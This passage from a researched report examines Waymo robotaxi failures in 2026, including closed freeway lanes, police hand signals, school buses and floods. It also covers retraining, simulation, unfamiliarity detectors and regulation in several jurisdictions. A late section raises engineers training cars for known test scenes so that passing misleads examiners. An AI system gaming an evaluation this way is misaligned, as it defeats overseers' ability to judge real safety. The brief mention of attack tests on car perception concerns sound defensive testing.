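The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing all the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead, a maneuver called a traffic break. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

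Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more drove into a coned-off construction area on 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company stopped freeway rides the same day in all five markets that had them, which by then included Miami and Austin. Waymo has continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

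On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November it had no final remedy, only an interim one of keeping driverless cars off freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no date for a decision.

### Hand signals and school buses

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's signal to stop, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The software did not keep the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight, so when the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction.

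A fault like this looks easier to correct than the freeway problem, because engineers can describe the missing rule, which is that an instruction to stop applies until the officer changes it. They still have to decide what the car should do if the officer leaves. If the car can't recognise that the instruction has ended, it could wait at the junction indefinitely.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed this update on 6 November, about six months after the crash. In June, Waymo had updated its whole freeway fleet in 13 days, so a company can send out a repair quickly even when finding and testing it takes months.

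The school bus recall is a less encouraging case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo limited the recall to software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November. If that range is right, an update introduced the fault. Waymo's cars have continued to pass stopped buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

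An earlier federal investigation of Waymo opened in May 2024, after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations, and closed after the company updated its software. This is some evidence that software updates can fix failures, but a regulator can close a case without measuring how often the same failures still happen.

### Collecting rare scenes

To retrain a driving system after a failure, engineers search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes and label what the car should have detected or done. They add these scenes to the training data and adjust the network. They then run the new version on old recordings to check that it hasn't become worse at something else, and release it to a few cars before the rest.

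Finding enough examples of rare situations takes a lot of driving. In 2025 Waymo published 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Recording 12 hours of them would take at least 40,000 hours of driving (12 / 0.0003). A large fleet can do that in days, which gives it an advantage over a company with 50 test cars. But engineers find only the situations they know to look for, or those in which the car behaved oddly enough to be noticed.

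Testing the repaired network on the same kind of scene can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose engineers have recordings of 100 closures, 90 marked by signs and 10 by cones, and hold back a random tenth for testing. The test will contain about nine closures with signs and one with cones, so a network that has learned to recognize only signs could score 90%. In a harder test, engineers would train the network without any cones and then test it on closures marked by them. That score would be a much better guide to how the network will handle the next surprise, which also won't be in its training set.

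### Disasters in a learned simulator

Engineers can also create scenes that their cars have never encountered. The older method is to replay a recorded drive with something changed, such as the speed of another car. A newer method uses a world model, a network trained to predict what the sensors would register next, given the scene so far and what the car does. The driving software reacts to the generated scene, the world model generates the result, and this repeats until the drive ends, safely or not.

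In February 2026, Waymo announced its world model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change a scene with a written description. Waymo's examples included a tornado, a flooded residential street and an elephant on the road. The demonstrations did not measure whether practice in generated disasters makes a car safer in real ones.

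Two months after the announcement, a flood swept away the empty Waymo in San Antonio. The incident shows that a company can generate a hazard in simulation without its cars being able to handle that hazard on the road. It doesn't show that simulation failed, because Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it had ever tested the car's software in a generated flood.

Simulators are more reliable for testing some faults than others. In the June recall, Waymo said one cause was that its cars wrongly prioritized construction zones relative to other freeway hazards. Engineers can test that in a simulated closure even if the cones look slightly artificial, because the fault lies in what the car does after detecting them. Varying five features of the closure, such as cone spacing and traffic speed, across ten values each gives 100,000 versions to run.

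Perception is harder to test this way because the generated sensor data have to be accurate. A world model trained mainly on dry roads could generate a convincing image of a flood along with lidar data that no real flood would produce. A car trained on that data might learn to detect simulated floodwater without being able to recognize the real thing.

The 100,000 closures also vary only in ways that somebody thought of. If they are all stationary, they don't include a traffic break, in which the closure is a patrol car moving down the freeway.

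### Models that reason in words

A person who has never seen a traffic break can usually work out that they shouldn't pass the police, because the police have their lights on and are holding everyone back. A model trained on both images and text might make the same inference, because driving handbooks and news stories describe situations that are missing from the driving data. This is probably the best reason to think that future systems will generalise better than past ones.

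Such a model can describe the scene, list the objects that matter and choose a manoeuvre before it produces a path. In 2024, Waymo's researchers found that written reasoning improved the planning of their experimental model EMMA by 6.7%. Nvidia reported in 2025 that its Alpamayo-R1 model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path.

These gains are modest, and most are in how closely the planned path matches recorded driving, averaged over many scenes. One terrible plan in 10,000 scenes barely changes that average. The model's written reasoning can also be fluent but wrong, or have little to do with the path it then plans.

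Response time is another constraint. A car at 65 mph travels 29 metres a second. Nvidia reported a response time of 99 milliseconds, or about 3 metres of travel, which is acceptable. A larger model that took two seconds would respond after 58 metres, when the car might already be past the first cones. Waymo hasn't said whether its cars used its own slower vision-language model in any of the incursions, or what the model's output was if they did.

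### Detecting the unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each input is, so that the car can respond cautiously to scenes it can't interpret. The simplest ones use the network's confidence. For example, the detector accepts an input if the network's most likely label for an object, such as "car", has a probability of 98%, and raises an alarm if the probability is only 40%. Others measure how far the network's internal features for the input are from those for its training examples.

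Engineers must choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant measured the resulting errors in 2017 with a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. At a setting that let through 95% of familiar pictures, the simple confidence method also let through 34.7% of pictures from an unfamiliar collection, while their improved method let through 4.3%.

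That was a large improvement on an easy problem, but the setting still rejected one in 20 familiar pictures. A car that made one check every second would have about 60 false alarms in a 20-minute trip. Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting would remove many of the false ones but delay the car's response to a real hazard.

The table shows the choice with invented numbers. A fleet drives 500,000 miles a day, close to Waymo's recent pace, and meets an unfamiliar hazard once every 100,000 miles, or five times a day. The last two columns give the total daily harm, expressed as an equivalent number of needless stops, under two assumptions about how bad a missed hazard is.

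| Detector setting | Hazards missed per day | Needless stops per day | Harm if a miss is as bad as 1,000 stops | Harm if a miss is as bad as 100,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 1%; one false stop per 100 miles | 0.05 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| Misses 10%; one false stop per 10,000 miles | 0.5 | 50 | 550 | 50,050 |
| Misses 50%; one false stop per million miles | 2.5 | 0.5 | About 2,500 | About 250,000 |

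The middle setting is best in the first case, and the most sensitive setting is best in the second. The best setting varies because stopping at a quiet kerb does much less harm than stopping in a freeway lane. A well-designed car would therefore respond in stages. It could slow down and leave more room at the first alarm, request help if the alarm persisted, and stop only if it had somewhere safe to do so.

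The table's figures are also based on false alarms being spread evenly over the day. In an emergency, many occur at once, as the requests about dark traffic signals did during San Francisco's blackout. A detector with a tolerable number of false alarms on a normal Saturday could then fill the streets with waiting cars.

I would expect a detector to help less with construction zones than with floods.

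Cones, signs and patrol cars all appear in ordinary training data, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs may give each a low score even when their arrangement means the lane is closed. A network can also assign high confidence to a wrong output, and a detector based on that confidence will miss the error.

### Pauses, closed areas, staff and fallback stops

Operators can also reduce the harm without making the cars any better at driving. Much depends on how much notice an event gives.

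| Event | Usual notice | What an operator can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Days | Withdraw the fleet |
| Planned roadworks or power shutoff | Hours to days | Close the area to its cars |
| Heavy rain | Hours, but rarely street by street | Pause service or avoid low roads |
| Wildfire | Minutes to days | Close the area and the evacuation routes |
| Earthquake | Seconds at best | Slow the cars and clear junctions |
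| Sudden blackout, gas explosion or shooting | None | Nothing specific to the event |
| Police traffic break | None beyond the flashing lights | Nothing specific to the event |

Forecasts help with the slower events. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all the affected cars had the changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA's recall letter. Waymos still entered floodwater in May. A citywide forecast can't show which underpass will flood, so the operator has to either pause service for many harmless storms or accept that some cars will encounter floodwater.

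For planned roadworks, the operator can get the schedule from the highway authority, mark the closed lanes on its map and route its cars around them. The Phoenix closures in April were planned, so this could have prevented all six incursions there if the schedules were accurate. Routing from a schedule fails when crews start early, move the cones or close a lane after a crash.

The cars can supply the missing information by alerting each other to closures. In total, 18 Waymos drove into closures on four days (19 April, 18 May, 5 November and 9 November). If each day's cars entered the same closure one after another, an immediate alert from the first could have prevented up to 14 of the 24 incursions reported for the year. The true number may be lower. For example, Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the three Burlingame entries as separate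 occasions. An alert also requires the first car, or somebody watching it, to recognise that the lane is closed.

More remote staff would shorten the queues in a blackout, but the operator would have to hire enough for the worst hour instead of the average one. Staff also respond too slowly to prevent most freeway incursions. A car at 65 mph travels 290 metres if it waits 10 seconds for an answer. Waymo's June remedy therefore gave remote assistance a larger role in getting cars out of construction zones they had already entered.

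When the network fails, the car has to stop safely by itself. It needs a stored list of suitable places, such as wide shoulders and car parks, and has to keep checking which ones it can still reach. If it loses its connection for longer than a set time, it should drive to one of them. On a freeway with no shoulder, the next exit may be a mile ahead, which takes 55 seconds to reach at 65 mph, so the car must be able to drive without help for at least that long.

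An operator can test this remedy by cutting the connection to a moving car on a closed track. It is the most useful operational remedy for events without warning, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing what has happened, although it needs a passable road.

### What the repeated incursions show

The sceptics' prediction was largely right about freeways. Waymo made corrections in April, June and early November, and more cars entered closures after each one. The June correction is the strongest evidence because it changed how the software recognised construction zones and responded to them. To a person, a lane closed by cones in October is much the same problem as one closed in May. If the software had learned the general idea of a closed lane, it should have handled most of the later cases.

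The other two corrections are weaker evidence about generalisation. They mainly limited where the cars went or improved their information about closures, so their failure may only mean that the information was incomplete. Waymo also hasn't published a full explanation of the autumn incursions. The cars may have failed to recognise the closures, or they may have recognised them and again prioritised something else, which would be a decision-making fault that more training images of cones wouldn't fix.

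These reports also don't show whether the June update made incursions rarer. There were 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars passed equally many closures in both periods, and each incursion was independent, the change in the rate could have been anywhere from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 90%. The incursions came in clusters, so the uncertainty is wider than that. Waymo had also extended freeway service to Miami and Austin, so its cars may have passed more closures in the autumn. If they passed three times as many, the rate per closure fell by about 72%.

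Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incursions but, by the same reasoning as for emergencies, that record is compatible with a chance of collision as high as 24% per incursion. Road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

The number of closures the cars handled correctly is missing. If they passed 1,000 in the autumn, they entered about one in 90, which would be a serious defect in a basic driving skill. If they passed 100,000, they entered about one in 9,000. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone, but without a rate for them, we can't tell whether one in 9,000 would be worse.

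## What regulators and researchers ask operators to prove

Federal rules don't require Waymo to count the freeway closures its cars handle correctly or to disclose how far they drive. Operators also don't have to report whether a human was supervising during those miles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it discloses its mileage voluntarily, while for every other fleet the public has only a list of crashes.

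The list is also hard to interpret. It included 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and IIHS judged that only 22% would probably have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. Waymo had 89 of those and Cruise had 50, but these counts alone don't show which company drove better. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

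NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the agency's crash-reporting order as an enforcement tool that lets investigators learn of crashes quickly. The agency received 517 reports of crashes involving driving systems between mid-June and the end of 2025. Its contacts with companies, including makers of driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. So the order helps NHTSA find defects, but it covers only crashes, and a hundred robotaxis could stop across a city without triggering a report.

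### Safety cases and other kinds of proof

Even complete crash statistics would mostly describe ordinary driving. For rarer conditions, testers can run scenario tests, which put the car in a chosen scene on a track or in simulation, such as a junction during a blackout with a fire engine approaching from the left. Unlike a real blackout, the scene can be repeated hundreds of times with small changes, but the results cover only scenes that somebody thought of.

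A safety case, the structured argument that Waymo prepares before releasing software, can bring several kinds of evidence together. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For a blackout, the main claim might be that the fleet won't seriously obstruct the city, and the argument might need four smaller claims:

- The cars recognise dark signals. The evidence could be past crossings.
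- They can cross without asking for help. The evidence could be scenario tests.
- Remote staff can answer the requests that remain. The evidence could be a rehearsal at peak load.
- A car that loses its connection can still reach a safe place. The evidence could be a track test.

If an expert is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Writing the argument down shows where more evidence would help most. A written argument is also the only one of these methods that can cover an emergency nobody has experienced or rehearsed. However, the operator usually writes it and can leave out a claim without noticing. Before December 2025, a detailed argument about unlit traffic signals could easily have omitted the queue for remote staff.

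An outside auditor can check whether the evidence supports the company's claims and whether staff follow its procedures. An auditor who knew nothing about neural networks could have found the hotline problem before the blackout by comparing Waymo's emergency plan with the city's call records from June 2025.

Drills test the cars, the staff and the telephone line together, so they can expose faults in the connections between them. Physical attack tests can expose similar faults under deliberate deception, provided the testers attack a whole car. Failing a drill or an attack test is strong evidence of a fault, but passing one is weaker evidence of safety, because the next emergency or attacker will be different.

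### What NHTSA and Texas require

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that a car that cannot handle them has a "functional insufficiency". He asked developers to focus their resources on the problem and promised meetings by the end of the month. He mentioned NHTSA's enforcement powers but set no test, repair deadline or specific penalty.

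If emergency scenes are common, as Morrison argues, operators can't excuse failures there as freak events. But a large fleet can also measure common events, so an operator could answer him by publishing how many emergency scenes its cars encountered and how many they obstructed.

Texas has more specific rules, but they demand little evidence about how a car drives. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company to get state authorization before it carries passengers or goods without a human driver. The company must state in writing that its cars can obey traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. The cars must also be registered and insured. The state has to approve any application with complete paperwork. The law's minimal risk condition, like SAE International's, concerns only the risk of a collision, so a car could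 meet it while blocking a fire engine.

The company must also give the state a plan that explains to emergency crews how to reach support staff, move or tow the car, and tell whether the driving system is on. *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the Texas Department of Public Safety, lists 18 such plans, including those for Waymo, Tesla and Zoox robotaxis. These plans could save time at a fire, but they mostly cover what crews should do after a car has got in the way.

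According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorization requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026. Authorizations are free and don't expire. The department says it is unlikely to act against an operator unless serious injury or death is at stake, so it might not act in many cases where a vehicle blocks a lane. Even in a serious case, it must first give the operator time to correct the fault. If the operator appeals a suspension and the state doesn't hold a hearing within 60 days of the final decision, the authorization automatically takes effect again.

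Texas cities can't make up for these limits with their own rules, because the law bars them from regulating driverless cars. Even after the incidents in Austin, Dallas and San Antonio, those cities can ask the operator to take part in a drill before the fleet grows, but they can't require it.

### California's emergency zones and response times

California approved broader rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires operators to give first responders a way to override the system and move the car by hand, and to answer their calls within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo lasted about five minutes on average, mostly on hold.

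Local emergency officials in California can now send operators an electronic message marking an area that robotaxis must leave or avoid. The operator has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. Some companies objected that a draft of the rules went beyond the state law on these messages. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department then aligned its definition with the law, which requires the operator to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area.

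Even if an operator sends the instruction within two minutes, some cars may still be in the zone after that because they are stuck in traffic or out of contact. The department also says that cars already inside the zone must leave, and it can restrict or suspend the permits of operators whose cars don't. These requirements should help more at a building fire or a shooting than in an earthquake that cuts off the network.

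The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Police can also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what matters is what happens after the notice. The department has a stronger power, which is to limit a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. For example, it could bar an operator from driving in heavy rain but let it continue in fair weather.

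An operator must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying them commercially. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would average 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 39% chance of completing that distance without an injury crash. If one mile in 10,000 is driven during a disaster, each test phase would include five disaster miles on average. The requirement can therefore expose a very bad driving system, but it provides almost no evidence about rare events.

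That leaves the safety case to cover them. The adopted text of California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the case to address AI safety, cybersecurity, mechanical and electronic faults, the system's intended behaviour and daily operations. However, the operator submits a "comprehensive description" of the case and a description of its evidence, and the department can choose whether to consult outside experts. The department also asks the operator to certify that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, but the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define that term. So two reviewers could read the same evidence about earthquakes and disagree about whether the car qualifies.

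California fills part of the gap in federal data by requiring figures on mileage, hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars. An official count of immobilised cars could show how often fleets block the road without hitting anyone. For a permit application, however, the rules require total test miles in the operating domain, which can't show how a car performed in floods or at traffic signals that had lost power.

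### UN, British and Chinese rules

Governments adopted a global technical regulation on driving systems at the United Nations on 24 June 2026, along with a companion UN Regulation. NHTSA says the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted for them. The January draft of the global regulation included a safety case, a company system for managing safety, checks on the test environment and monitoring after release. This approach suits rare events better than a mileage target because the manufacturer has to argue that it has considered such events and keep looking for ones it missed.

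The global regulation doesn't bind American operators by itself. NHTSA would have to write its own rule, and in March 2026 it began work on performance requirements for driving systems. American vehicle safety standards must be objective, and their test procedures must let a manufacturer confirm that its vehicles comply. Judging a safety case involves opinion, so a safety case requirement may be hard to write as such a standard.

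Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter human comparison than most American crash studies. Its safety principles must aim for driving systems at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, so regulators will need other evidence, such as scenario tests that compare the systems with human drivers.

The Chinese government publicly confirmed a safety review after the Wuhan outage, but not the reported halt to new permits. *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, says three ministries met on 14 April and ordered nationwide self-inspections after "recent safety events". The People's Government of Hunan Province gives the same account in *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026).

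Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported a permit halt that barred companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, The Standard). Bloomberg later reported that the review ended in late June and some cities had started issuing permits again (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, The Star, 2026). The halt probably happened, since the reports fit the ministries' public order, but no official document confirms it.

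The regulators may know the cause of the outage and may have made Baidu correct it. But until the cause is published, other operators and the public can't check whether the same fault could stop another fleet. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for driving systems, and public consultation on it closed the day before the ministries met, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements*.

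### Tests that could decide between the two views

None of these authorities has published the results of a test that cuts a fleet's signals and communications at the same time. Four kinds of test would provide evidence that the two sides lack. Both sides should agree on the pass marks beforehand, so that neither can reinterpret a bad result.

| Test | Result that would favour relying on the everyday record | Result that would favour separate proof |
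|---|---|---|
| Fleet drill with traffic signals and mobile networks off | Nearly all cars clear emergency routes without help, in several drills | Many cars stop in traffic together and people have to move them |
| Miles, encounters and failures for each condition | Failures stay below human rates in rain, at dark signals and at closures | The overall average hides a condition where the cars do worse than people |
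| Human drivers in the same rare scenes | People enter water or closed lanes more often than the driving system | The driving system makes these mistakes more often |
| Independent attacks on complete cars, with the method kept secret | Attacks cause brief braking at most | One method repeatedly causes a crash or a long stop in traffic |

A city could hold the fleet drill at night in a district closed to other traffic. Its engineers would turn off the traffic lights while the operator disabled the cars' modems, which is safer than jamming everyone's phones. The cars then couldn't depend on a remote assistant or on California's two-minute order. A fire engine and an ambulance would drive routes the operator didn't know, and observers would record how long each was delayed and how long the last robotaxi took to get somewhere safe.

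The operator should rehearse its remote assistance separately, since cars without a connection can't send requests. It could replay the requests from the San Francisco blackout to its staff at increasing speed until the waits became too long. This would show what rate of requests the staff could sustain for hours, without putting any cars on the road.

An operator that reports failures by condition must also count the times its cars handled each condition correctly. To show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one road closure in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. A large fleet might encounter that many closures quickly, but could take years to encounter that many floods. The cars' logs can't provide a full count, because a car that fails to recognise a closure won't record it. To find the missed closures, auditors would have to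 compare the cars' routes with highway schedules and camera footage.

Researchers could put human drivers and the driving system in the same simulated scenes. If people entered floodwater in 10% of runs and the system did so in 5%, about 430 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The scenes would have to vary, since the same software would mostly repeat one result in identical scenes. People also drive more carefully when they know someone is watching, so cameras at flood-prone underpasses and roadworks could check the simulation by counting how many human drivers and robotaxis go past the same barrier.

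For the attack tests, outside researchers would choose their methods and keep them secret from the operator. They would attack a complete car on a closed track, with dummies in place of people. They would also run trials with harmless objects of similar size, to show whether the car reacted to the deception or just to an unusual object. If 60 independent attempts with one method caused no crash, the upper limit on its success rate would be about 5%. Testing 20 methods that thoroughly would take 1,200 runs, or 300 hours at 15 minutes each. The researchers should publish a result for each method instead of an average.

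### Cost, secrecy and training for the test

Drills take cars out of service, and operators can argue that this delays a technology that prevents injuries. For Waymo, the effect would be tiny. Its cars each drive about 125 miles a day, so a drill that kept 100 of them off the road for a day would remove 12,500 miles of driving. If people drove those miles instead, they would have about 0.04 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars, or one for every 26 drills.

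Cost is a better objection for a small company, because a track, observers and outside researchers are about as expensive for ten cars as for a thousand. Koopman and Cummings told Cyprus Mail that operators should need further permits as their fleets pass a certain size. Regulators could make the most expensive drills a condition of those permits, so a company would pay for one when its fleet became large enough to block a city.

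Operators also want to protect trade secrets. When Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate, he cited their refusal to disclose how often remote staff intervene, though he accepted that remote assistance isn't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. A monthly rate of requests for remote help per thousand miles would reveal little about how the software works. Companies that comment on NHTSA's proposals can already file a confidential version alongside a redacted public one, and operators could submit more sensitive safety evidence the same way.

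Secrecy is easier to justify after a successful attack, because someone could copy the method before every car is fixed. Researchers could tell the operator and the regulator first, then publish the result after a fixed period, without the details needed to repeat the attack. But if the operator could delay publication indefinitely, the public would learn only about attacks that failed.

Engineers can train a car for any test whose details they know. If the test always uses the same streets and the same pattern of cones, a pass may show only that the car has learned that course. Examiners can publish the skills they test but choose the scenes at random, as a driving examiner does with the route. They can also hold back one kind of scene until the test, then release it for training and replace it the following year. The results would be harder to compare from year to year, but they would be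 better evidence of how the car handles situations it hasn't been trained for.

A secret test may conflict with American law if it is part of a federal safety standard, because manufacturers must be able to make sure their vehicles comply. Regulators could use permits instead. NHTSA can attach conditions, and later change them, when it exempts a vehicle from a safety standard, for example because the vehicle has no steering wheel. A drill could be one of those conditions, but it wouldn't apply to robotaxis that already meet the standards and need no exemption. California's permits cover both kinds of car, so a state requirement for drills would reach more of the fleet.
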